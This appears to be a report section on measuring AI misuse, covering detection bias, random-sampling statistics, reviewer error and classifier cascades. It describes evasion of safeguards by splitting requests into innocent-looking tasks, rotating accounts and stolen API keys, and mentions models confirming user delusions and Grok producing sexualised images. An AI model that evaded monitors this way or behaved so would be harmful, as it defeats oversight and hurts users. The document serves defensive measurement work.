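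The number of articles an operation published was a poor guide to its severity rating. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Most of the articles that investigators found drew little visible response, and the operation rated a two. The highest rating went to an account whose user in the Central African Republic wrote pro-Russian material for a local radio station, so that operation already had a broadcaster to carry its message.

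### One actor, several accounts

Anthropic describes several cases in which counting accounts would hide how concentrated the misuse was. In one, a person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to write fake political news, switching between them to avoid usage limits and detection. A custom program requested the material in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, but that averages about 52 headlines and 10 stories per account, so each account might have looked like a minor offender's.

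In Iran, two linked units that built surveillance tools held 16 accounts between them. One belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. Another Iranian actor spread malware development over 16 nominally separate organisations, each with one user. Claude refused nine out of ten of this actor's openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the actor split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

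A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, tracking 42 organisations and breaking into at least 14. The activist ran the whole campaign on other people's accounts, using software that searched for exposed API keys and rotated among the stolen ones. The harmful requests were therefore mixed with the owners' legitimate traffic. Counted by account, this looks like a little misuse by many customers, but one person was responsible for all of it.

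Auditors can also mistake many users for one. Anthropic investigated an account that had helped write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The application was one customer's work and took about an hour. Attributing all of the account's activity to one person would have badly misjudged both that person and the other customers.

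Even if a provider could link all of an actor's accounts on its platform, it would see only part of the actor's activity, because actors use several companies' models. Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. The campaign's operator might look like a minor user to either company.

These cases show that one actor can be behind many accounts, but not how common this is, because they are all cases in which investigators managed to link the accounts. To measure how common it is, a provider would need to take a representative sample of offending accounts, try to link each one to others, and report how many links it found.

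### How detection distorts the picture

Studying only the offenders who were caught can make misuse look much more concentrated than it is. Suppose that a provider has a 1% chance of noticing any given harmful conversation, and that it investigates an account as soon as it notices one. The chance that it catches an account with k harmful conversations is

1 − 0.99^k

The chance of catching an account is 1% if it has one harmful conversation and about 39% if it has 50. If 10,000 accounts have one harmful conversation each and 100 accounts have 50 each, the heavy offenders have 5,000 of the 15,000 harmful conversations, or 33%. The provider would catch about 100 of the light offenders and 40 of the heavy ones. Heavy offenders would then have about 2,000 of the 2,100 harmful conversations among the caught accounts, or 95%.

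Evasion has the opposite effect, making misuse look less concentrated than it is. If one of the heavy offenders splits 50 conversations among 50 accounts, each account has a 1% chance of discovery. The provider might still catch one account, but unless it linked that account to the rest, it would record another light offender. Skilled actors are more likely to split their activity this way, so the offenders missing from the data may include some of the most harmful. The net effect of the two biases is unknown.

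Publication narrows the set of cases further. Anthropic's September report favours notable cases and covers only cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and the copying of its models. It does not cover sexual content or harassment by individuals, so their absence is not evidence of how common they are.

Investigators also find more misuse where they have reason to look. Journalists and researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group gave Anthropic the tip that exposed the radio operation. Similar propaganda from a country that no outside group was watching might have continued unnoticed.

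OpenAI's threat reports also focus on selected cases, so they have the same limits. OpenAI's total of disrupted networks also gives a large state operation the same weight as a handful of fraudsters. Estimating how misuse is distributed would require the number of accounts and harmful conversations in each network.

### Which harms look concentrated

In organised fraud, a single operator can produce a very large volume of harmful messages. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and generated about 2.36 million messages. Matching that total over the same period would take nearly 17,000 people each sending ten harmful messages a day. No single exchange revealed the fraud, because the studio's instructions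 to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app. Threat reports rarely cover small frauds by individuals, so their combined volume is unknown.

Most of the harm from state surveillance and serious hacking seems to come from a few severe cases, since the work of a few people can affect millions. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant to Mali's state intelligence service, used the model to build a system that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not affect the system, which runs on the agency's own computers. In another case, criminals who broke into one software company used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The evidence for concentration is stronger here than for other harms, because even many undiscovered minor offenders would be unlikely to do as much damage together.

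It is harder to tell how misuse is spread across users for biological weapons. Hundreds of ChatGPT users have asked how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025, according to *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some received step-by-step instructions that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. ChatGPT has several hundred million users, so this is on the order of one user in a million.

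That makes such requests very rare, but it does not mean that a few persistent users send most of them. The Decoder does not report how many requests each user sent, and the group may include students, novelists and people testing the model's limits. If hundreds of people each asked once or twice, auditors would get little warning from an account's history. The possible harm would still be concentrated in the very few queries whose answers gave real help to someone able and willing to use it. There is no public evidence that any of these users carried out an attack.

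Scientists with access to laboratories present a different problem. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic estimated that the model had given mainly clerical help, as the researcher was using older, weaker versions. Volume was therefore a poor measure of severity here too, since the model contributed little despite the many messages and alarming subject.

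Sexual content is probably much more widespread. It dominates the flagged messages in WildChat, and an outside sample of images made by Grok, xAI's model, suggests that Grok has produced a very large number of sexualised ones. Both sources count messages or images, not users, so they don't show how many users were responsible. The repeated use of Narotica suggests a core of heavy users within a larger group, as with toxic tweets. The content also ranges in severity from erotic fiction that harms nobody to sexual images of real people made without their consent.

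Everyday abuse, such as insults and threats, also seems to come from many people. In the LMSYS conversations, jailbreak attempts clustered in the user's opening message, whereas insults and threats accumulated over the session. Zeng and colleagues interpret the jailbreak attempts as planned misuse and the abuse as growing frustration. Frustration can affect almost any user, which fits the broad spread of toxic language on Twitter. But insulting a chatbot harms nobody directly, and no published data show how many users ask a model to help them abuse another person.

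## Uniform random sampling

The main advantage of uniform random sampling is that auditors don't need to know in advance what harm looks like, so they can find misuse nobody thought to look for. Users also can't make a request less likely to be sampled by rewording it.

Auditors can calculate the likely error of an estimate from a random sample. If their judgements are sound, they need only the number of conversations they reviewed and the number they judged harmful.

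The disadvantage is that reviewers need a lot of time to find each harmful conversation. At the imaginary provider, where one conversation in 2,000 is harmful, reviewers who read 10,000 conversations a week find about five harmful ones. If each review takes three minutes, they spend about 100 hours reading for each one they find.

### The chance of catching a misuser

Suppose reviewers read a random fraction s of all conversations, and a user has k harmful ones. The chance that they read at least one of the k is

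1 − (1 − s)^k

| Harmful conversations | 0.1% of traffic reviewed | 1% reviewed | 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 3% | 27% |
| 50 (one week of a misuser at the imaginary provider) | 4.9% | 39% | 99.5% |
| 600 (twelve weeks) | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

The imaginary provider reviews 0.1% of its traffic, so it has a 4.9% chance of catching a given misuser in a week and a 45% chance in twelve weeks. It can expect to find about five of its 100 misusers in the first week. On average, the first harmful conversation that reviewers see from a misuser is that person's 1,000th, after 20 weeks of misuse. To have a 50% chance of catching a given misuser within a week, the provider would have to review about 138,000 conversations, nearly 14 times its capacity.

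People who need only a few conversations are much harder to catch. Someone with three harmful conversations has a 0.3% chance of being caught, and a single conversation that helps a poisoner has a 99.9% chance of going unread. Random sampling therefore offers almost no protection when a few very severe queries cause most of the harm, as they may with biological weapons.

### Measuring a rare rate

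Finding five harmful conversations in a sample of 10,000 gives only a rough estimate of prevalence. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples, runs from 0.016% to 0.117%, so its upper end is about seven times its lower end.

For a true prevalence p and an acceptable error d, expressed as a share of p, the number of reviews needed is about

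n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × d²)

At a prevalence of 0.05%, an estimate within 20% of the truth takes about 192,000 reviews, or 19 weeks of the provider's capacity. An estimate within 10% takes four times as many. The precision depends mainly on the number of harmful conversations in the sample. If there are c of them, the margin of error is roughly 1.96/√c of the estimate. A sample of 192,000 would contain about 96, which gives the 20% margin.

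Small samples are also slow to reveal changes. If misuse doubled, the expected weekly count would rise from five to ten. But even with no change, one week's count would exceed the previous week's by five or more about 8% of the time. Comparing four weeks with the next four would make a doubling much clearer, since chance alone would produce a rise from 20 to 40 about once in 1,000 comparisons.

The provider's total traffic hardly affects these calculations, as long as the sample is a small part of it. But the chance of catching a particular person depends on the fraction of traffic reviewed. If traffic grew tenfold while review capacity and prevalence stayed the same, the estimate of prevalence would be just as precise, but the weekly chance of catching a misuser with 50 harmful conversations would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%.

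AI reviewers have made large samples much cheaper to review. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest uses an AI model to label a sample of its content every day. This costs less than a tenth as much as purely human review and takes about a fifteenth of the time.

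### When reviewers find nothing

Traffic can contain harmful conversations even when a random sample has none. If the true prevalence is p, the chance that n random conversations include no harmful ones is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on prevalence of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three.

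If reviewers find no harmful conversations in a sample of 10,000, the upper bound on the harmful share is thus 0.03%, which still allows for 3,000 harmful conversations a week at the imaginary provider. To support a claim that fewer than one conversation in a million is harmful, they would have to read 3 million without finding a harmful one.

The same arithmetic limits how well random sampling can reveal unexpected harm. A new kind of misuse has to appear in about 3,000 of the week's 10 million conversations before a sample of 10,000 has a 95% chance of including an example. A new scam that appears in 100 conversations a week has about a 10% chance of being sampled in one week and a 70% chance over twelve weeks. After twelve weeks, reviewers would probably have seen only one or two examples and might not recognise a pattern.

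*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook policies that only one item in 10,000 to one in 100,000 violates. The company could obtain about 1,000 human labels a day for each policy. In a uniform sample of that size, reviewers would see one violation every 10 to 100 days on average. Facebook sampled riskier items more heavily, but on many days reviewers still found no violations.

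For these policies, Facebook reported the upper end of the plausible range rather than a best estimate. Its earlier method, bootstrapping, measures uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the labelled items. If none of those items is a violation, every new sample has a violation rate of zero, so the method wrongly shows no uncertainty. Torabi and colleagues replaced it with Bayesian methods, which combine the labels with a prior assumption about the rate and give a positive upper limit even when the labels include no violations.

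They could also pool labels over a longer period, but this would hide sudden rises. Facebook's specialists considered 30 days the longest usable window, which gave them about 30,000 labels. If a uniform sample of 30,000 contains no harmful items, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on the harmful share, so a month of labels could not have distinguished the top of Facebook's range from the bottom.

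### Sampling conversations or accounts

A provider could instead choose accounts at random and read everything on them. Accounts at the imaginary provider average ten conversations a week, so reading 1,000 accounts takes about as much work as reading 10,000 separate conversations. But only one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, so 1,000 random accounts have about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of including none of the 100 misusers.

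Sampling random conversations and sampling random accounts both find five harmful conversations a week on average. With random conversations, those five usually come from five different misusers. With random accounts, reviewers find no harmful conversations in nine weeks out of ten and at least 50 in the other. The variance of the prevalence estimate is therefore 50 times as high with random accounts, and the provider would need roughly 50 times as many reviews to get the same precision.

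Account sampling lets reviewers recognise campaigns whose individual conversations look innocent, such as the recruitment fraud described earlier. It also gives a direct estimate of the share of accounts that misuse the model. To estimate that share from a sample of conversations, auditors would have to correct for activity, because an account with 100 conversations is about ten times as likely to appear as one with ten.

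Reviewers would have less to read if they sampled conversations and opened an account's history only when a sampled conversation looked harmful or doubtful. Each misuser has 50 harmful conversations, so finding five misusers a week would add at least 250 conversations to the reviewers' load. This design would still miss campaigns in which no single conversation raises doubt.

### Average severity under a heavy tail

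Prevalence counts every harmful conversation equally. To estimate the total damage, a provider might ask reviewers to rate the severity of each sampled case, then average the ratings. If severity is heavy-tailed, this average will usually be too low. It is still unbiased, meaning that its mean over all possible samples would be correct.

If severity follows the Pareto distribution with α = 1.16, the worst 1% of harmful conversations account for about 53% of the damage. At the imaginary provider, these are 50 of the week's 5,000 harmful conversations. A sample with five harmful conversations has a 95% chance of missing all 50, and when it does, the estimated severity is on average less than half the true figure. In the rare weeks when the sample includes one, the estimate can be many times too high, and these overestimates balance the frequent underestimates.

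Larger samples help only slowly. Even a sample of 192,000 conversations, 96 of them harmful, has a 38% chance of containing none of the worst 1% of harmful conversations. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) notes that in some 80/20 power laws, 92% of observations lie below the true mean.

The historical record of war deaths may have the same bias. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the death tolls of past wars and used it to estimate their true average. When the analysis included smaller wars, the estimate was almost three times the recorded average. This result depends on the fitted tail, which would be even harder to estimate from a few dozen cases of AI misuse.

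Providers can avoid an unreliable average by reporting prevalence separately for each severity grade. This would give reliable estimates for common, mild misuse. For the most severe grades, reviewers will usually find no cases in the sample, so the provider could report only an upper bound.

### Reviewer error

The calculations so far assume that reviewers judge every conversation correctly. If they have recall r and a false positive rate f, the rate they measure is

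m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 0.05% of the imaginary provider's conversations are harmful, and its reviewers correctly flag 90% of those but also flag 0.1% of harmless ones. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, they would flag about 4.5 harmful ones and about ten harmless ones. They would label more than 99.8% of the sample correctly, but the measured rate of harm would be 0.145%, nearly three times the true rate.

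When harm is rare, false positives distort the estimate far more than missed cases do. Missing a tenth of the harmful conversations can lower the estimate by only a tenth, but false positives can multiply it. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune Pinterest's AI reviewer mainly to reduce false positives, and they recheck the labels before trusting a sudden rise in measured prevalence.

Rearranging the formula gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978:

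p = (m − f) / (r − f)

For the imaginary provider, this is (0.00145 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.05%, which is the true figure. Medical researchers usually write the formula in terms of specificity, which is 1 − f. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails when r equals f, because a reviewer who flags harmful and harmless conversations at the same rate provides no information about prevalence. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when r and f are close.

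At low prevalence, the correction is also very sensitive to small errors in f. The table below shows what happens if the provider assumes a false positive rate of 0.1% but the true rate is different.

| True false positive rate | Measured prevalence | Corrected prevalence (truth is 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.095% | below zero |
| 0.08% | 0.125% | 0.028% |
| 0.10% | 0.145% | 0.050% |
| 0.12% | 0.165% | 0.072% |

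A 20% error in f thus causes an error of more than 40% in the estimated prevalence. Even estimating f to within 20% would take a test set of about 96,000 conversations known to be harmless.

Even if the provider knows f exactly, chance variation in the sample can make the corrected estimate negative. This would happen in about 9% of weeks, when reviewers would label fewer than ten of the 10,000 conversations harmful. Statisticians sometimes replace negative estimates with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does for antibody tests. This avoids an impossible value but doesn't make the estimate more informative.

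The test set also has to resemble the traffic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating an AI reviewer's error rates from cases with known answers. Dobi and colleagues draw such cases from the same random sample they use to measure prevalence, because a set assembled for convenience can give the wrong error rates.

Rechecking the positives is often easier than correcting the estimate for false positives. The imaginary provider's reviewers label only 14 or 15 conversations harmful in a week, so experts could reread them all and remove most of the mistakes. The remaining error would come mainly from missed cases, which would lower the estimate by about a tenth.

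Rereading the conversations an AI reviewer flags doesn't reveal the harm it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI reviewer that looked for faults in the work of AI agents handling transactions, and found that it caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault present. In one test it flagged nothing, so the Rogan–Gladen correction had no signal to adjust. If the reviewer's recall r is known, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(r × n) for a sample of n conversations. If an AI reviewer catches a fifth of harmful conversations and flags none in a sample of 10,000, the upper bound is 0.15%, five times the bound with perfect recall.

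### Prevalence at Meta and YouTube

Social media companies have used random samples for years to measure how much harmful content people see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, samples views rather than posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post seen once. Facebook compares the measure to testing the concentration of pollutants in the air. Reviewers label the sampled content whether or not anyone has reported it, so the figure includes violations that the company's other systems missed.

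Facebook's first estimate for hate speech, covering July to September 2020, was 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views (Kantor, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put adult nudity at 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% over the same period, which Meta attributed to events in the news.

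YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which is the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. Google asked the statistician Barnett to assess how the company calculates it (*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, 2021). The rate was 0.18% in the first quarter of 2021, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. A uniform sample would need about 690,000 views to reach that margin. YouTube can use fewer, several hundred thousand a quarter, because it samples riskier videos more heavily and corrects for this in the estimate.

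Barnett found the method statistically sound. But Google paid for the assessment, and Barnett did not examine the quality of the reviewers' decisions or have access to the underlying data. The margin of error reflects only chance in drawing the sample, so it would be just as small if reviewers consistently misread the rules. Sarang reports in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that Meta also commissioned an assessment, from the accounting firm EY, which found Meta's figures for late 2021 fairly stated.

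Changes in labelling or in the rules can look like changes in harm. In late 2025, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributed the rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its policy on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

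Critics object that tiny percentages hide enormous totals. When YouTube first published its rate in 2021, it declined to give the number of views behind it, as the journalist Wakabayashi reported. The company said that a percentage put the problem in context. The head of an Australian campaign group compared Meta's approach to measuring Mount Everest in light-years, according to the Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*

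The institute calculated that Australian Facebook users each see hate speech about 5.8 times a year. It put the worldwide total for more than 3 billion users at 5.8 billion views a year, but at the Australian rate the total would be more than 17 billion. The objection applies to how companies present the figure, since anyone who knows the total traffic can turn a rate into a count. At the imaginary provider, a rate of 0.05% means 5,000 harmful conversations a week, or 260,000 a year. Publishing both the rate and the count would answer the objection.

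The institute also doubts the measurement. After Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically in January 2025, removals fell by 79%, but measured prevalence hardly changed. The institute concluded that either Meta had been removing huge amounts of content that nobody would have seen, or Meta's measure misses much of the hate speech people do see. A change in definition could also explain the result. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta had rewritten its rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Content that the rules allow does not count towards prevalence. Outsiders could settle the question by relabelling old and new samples under the same rules.

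### Random samples of AI output

Outsiders can sometimes measure the misuse of an AI model if its output is public. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

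The 95% confidence interval for the sexualised share is 64.3% to 65.6%, or about 2.97 to 3.03 million images. For images of children it is 0.42% to 0.61%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. With the same sample, the margin of error is about 1% of the estimate for the common category and about 20% of the estimate for the rare one.

Those intervals leave out labelling errors. An AI system helped to classify the images, and if it wrongly placed only 0.1% of the other images in the child category, about 20 of the 101 would be mistakes. The estimate also depends on the definition of "sexualised", which for this group included underwear and swimwear. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) separately estimated for the New York Times that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. The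 difference between 41% and 65% is far larger than the sampling error in the group's estimate.

Anthropic used a much larger sample to study a harm that most misuse filters are not designed to find. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for signs that Claude might be disempowering its users. They defined this as leading people towards false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or directing personal decisions that they might later regret. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe.

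The most common severe problem was reality distortion, such as confirming a user's delusions of persecution. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe distortion of value judgements appeared in one in 2,100 conversations, and severe distortion of actions in one in 6,000. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion.

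A sample of 10,000 would have contained about eight such cases. The full sample had about 1,140, enough for a 95% interval of roughly 0.072% to 0.080%. This interval treats conversations as independent, but one troubled user may have contributed several, so the true uncertainty is greater.

Classification error is probably a bigger concern. The filter missed slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but errors of one level can still matter. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the model had rated one in 20 moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the severe total.

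The study also shows that random sampling can reveal unexpected patterns. When the researchers grouped the conversations, they found users who asked Claude to script entire romantic exchanges and apparently sent the messages word for word. The researchers left out conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the results do not estimate deliberate misuse. Privacy rules also limited them to analyzing single conversations, so they could not tell how many users were affected.

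To look for changes over time, the researchers had to use conversations that users had submitted as feedback, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period. Signs of moderate or severe disempowerment became more common in these conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Anthropic acknowledges that the rise could reflect a change in who gives feedback or what they choose to rate. Repeated random samples would have avoided this problem because users would not have chosen which conversations were included.

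### The privacy of innocent users

Nearly everyone whose conversations appear in a random sample has done nothing to warrant scrutiny. At the imaginary provider, reviewers would read about 9,995 harmless conversations a week to find five harmful ones, and the conversations they read may be about illness, money or a failing marriage. A user who has ten conversations a week would have a 1% chance each week that a reviewer reads one of them, and about a 41% chance over a year.

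Providers can reduce the intrusion by having a model read the sample and showing staff only summaries of large groups of conversations. Clio, Anthropic's tool for this, prompts a model to summarise each conversation and leave out private details. It then groups similar summaries and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. A model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. They estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

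Clio has uncovered misuse that reviewers reading one conversation at a time would probably have missed. It found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Clio also showed, in a random sample, that the company's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

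These protections make rare harm harder to find. Clio would discard a single misuser's 50 conversations along with other small groups, however serious the misuse was. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is not useful for finding something like "a single example of extreme misuse". When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it therefore drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts.

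The privacy defence is therefore much stronger for measurement than for enforcement. A provider measuring prevalence doesn't need to know who wrote a conversation, so it can remove account details before review and publish only totals. To stop a misuser, it has to identify the account. Summarising conversations doesn't remove every privacy risk, because a model still processes the private text and may include private details in the summary. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how attackers might extract private information from summaries like those Clio produces.

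### Traffic outside the sampling frame

A random sample represents only the traffic the provider draws it from. If the provider deletes some conversations immediately, a larger sample of the stored ones can't show what the deleted ones contained.

Suppose the imaginary provider does not store a fifth of its conversations, and 0.05% of the rest are harmful. The overall prevalence is 0.04% if the unstored conversations are all harmless, but 0.14% if harmful conversations are ten times as common among them as among the stored ones. The provider can't tell from the stored traffic which figure is closer to the truth.

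The direction of the error depends on who uses the unstored service. OpenAI requires approval for zero data retention, which may keep out casual offenders, but an attacker who stole an approved customer's key would get the same privacy. The published Clio results and the disempowerment study cover only consumer use of Claude. Business traffic may differ greatly, so their rates may not apply to companies that use the model through the API. The Grok sample has a similar gap because it came from public posts on X, and people could also make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

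Providers can reduce these gaps without keeping the text. A model could classify a random sample of conversations as it processes them, and the provider could store only the number sampled and the number classified as harmful. Where logs stay in a customer's own storage, the customer's staff could review a random sample and report the same two numbers. But nobody could recheck the model's classifications once the text was deleted, so the provider would have to estimate the model's error rates from stored traffic and assume that the same rates apply to the deleted text.

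## Review triggered by a classifier

When a classifier selects the traffic to review, reviewers spend far less time on innocent users than they would with random sampling. But when harm is rare, most flags are false alarms even if the classifier is good. And because reviewers see only what the classifier flagged, their results don't show how much it missed.

### From score to action

The classifier's risk score is usually a number between 0 and 1. The provider picks a threshold, and conversations that score above it go into a review queue. Reviewers, who may be people or AI models, label each one harmful or harmless. The provider acts on the harmful ones, and developers add the labels to the classifier's training data so that the next version makes fewer of the same mistakes.

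OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking (a safety report published with the model) describes the company's version of this process for hacking. A fast classifier decides whether a message concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which threat category the reply belongs to and whether the user may see it. Accounts that collect enough flags get a deeper automated analysis and, in some cases, human review. OpenAI may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced hacking capabilities, or ban it.

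A classifier can also block messages without a reviewer, so review capacity doesn't limit how many it can block. For some customers with zero data retention, OpenAI automatically blocks messages that its classifiers rate as high-risk.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose the imaginary provider's classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 4,500 of the week's 5,000 harmful conversations and about 99,950 of the 9,995,000 harmless ones. The queue then holds about 104,450 conversations, more than ten times what reviewers can read, and only 4.3% of them are harmful.

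In general, with prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The imaginary provider would have to cut its false positive rate to 0.045%, or about one harmless conversation in 2,200, for half its flags to be correct at the same recall.

Even so, the classifier makes review much more productive. Reviewers who read 10,000 conversations chosen at random from the queue would find about 430 harmful ones, compared with five in an equally large random sample of all traffic.

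Test results often hide this problem because harmful examples make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor AI models, therefore uses the formula above to calculate precision at a realistic prevalence. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested classifiers that look for AI agents taken over by an attacker's instructions. One classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were.

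At 2% prevalence, precision also fell from 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary to 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks. A classifier for hacking could therefore be much less precise on a service popular with security professionals than on one used mainly for homework.

### Choosing a threshold

With a higher threshold, the classifier raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful conversations. The first row of this table describes the classifier above, and the other rows are invented to show a plausible trade-off.

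| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4.3% |
| Medium | 75% | 0.2% | 3,750 | 19,990 | 16% |
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 3,000 | 4,998 | 38% |
| Very high | 30% | 0.005% | 1,500 | 500 | 75% |

The high threshold produces a queue of about 8,000 conversations, so reviewers can read all of it. They find 3,000 harmful conversations a week rather than 430, although the classifier misses 2,000 instead of 500. The very high threshold gives the best precision but leaves four-fifths of the reviewers' time unused.

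A provider can get much the same benefit by ranking the queue by score. Reviewers start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time, so a low threshold only adds conversations they never reach. The threshold matters more when the classifier blocks answers automatically.

A higher threshold probably misses some kinds of harmful conversations more than others. Skilled offenders try to make their requests look innocent, so their conversations may score lower than those of careless offenders. The score also measures the classifier's confidence rather than the severity of the potential harm, so a blatant request for a spam email can score higher than a carefully worded question about a pathogen. This is a reason to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm.

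*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind chose thresholds for classifiers that look for hacking requests to its Gemini models. The company minimised a weighted sum of error rates in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the share of attacks missed. These weights apply to rates, and attacks are rare, so a single missed attack still counts for much more than a single false alarm. At the imaginary provider, one percentage point of the false positive rate is about 100,000 conversations, while one percentage point of missed attacks is 50, so one missed attack would count as much as 200 false alarms.

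### Cascades

Running a capable classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute. In a cascade, a classifier that needs less compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. Since the first stage doesn't refuse anything by itself, it can have a high false positive rate without annoying users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The model already computes these activations when it writes an answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial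 on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the language model, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The cascade needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language model on everything.

Google DeepMind's version uses two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a prompt as harmless below the lower threshold and harmful above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty ranges were wide.

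A cascade can also shrink the queue. Suppose the imaginary provider's first stage flags 95% of harmful conversations and 5.5% of harmless ones, and the second stage flags 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The final queue has about 4,500 harmful conversations and 5,500 harmless ones, almost exactly as many as reviewers can read. Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%, the same as for the single classifier, but precision is 45% instead of 4.3%.

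This calculation is optimistic, because harmless conversations that are hard for the first classifier to classify are likely to be hard for the second as well. If the second stage wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless conversations it received, the queue would have about 27,500 false alarms and precision would fall to 14%. Cascades therefore work best when the two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less closely with a language model's than two language models' scores did with each other.

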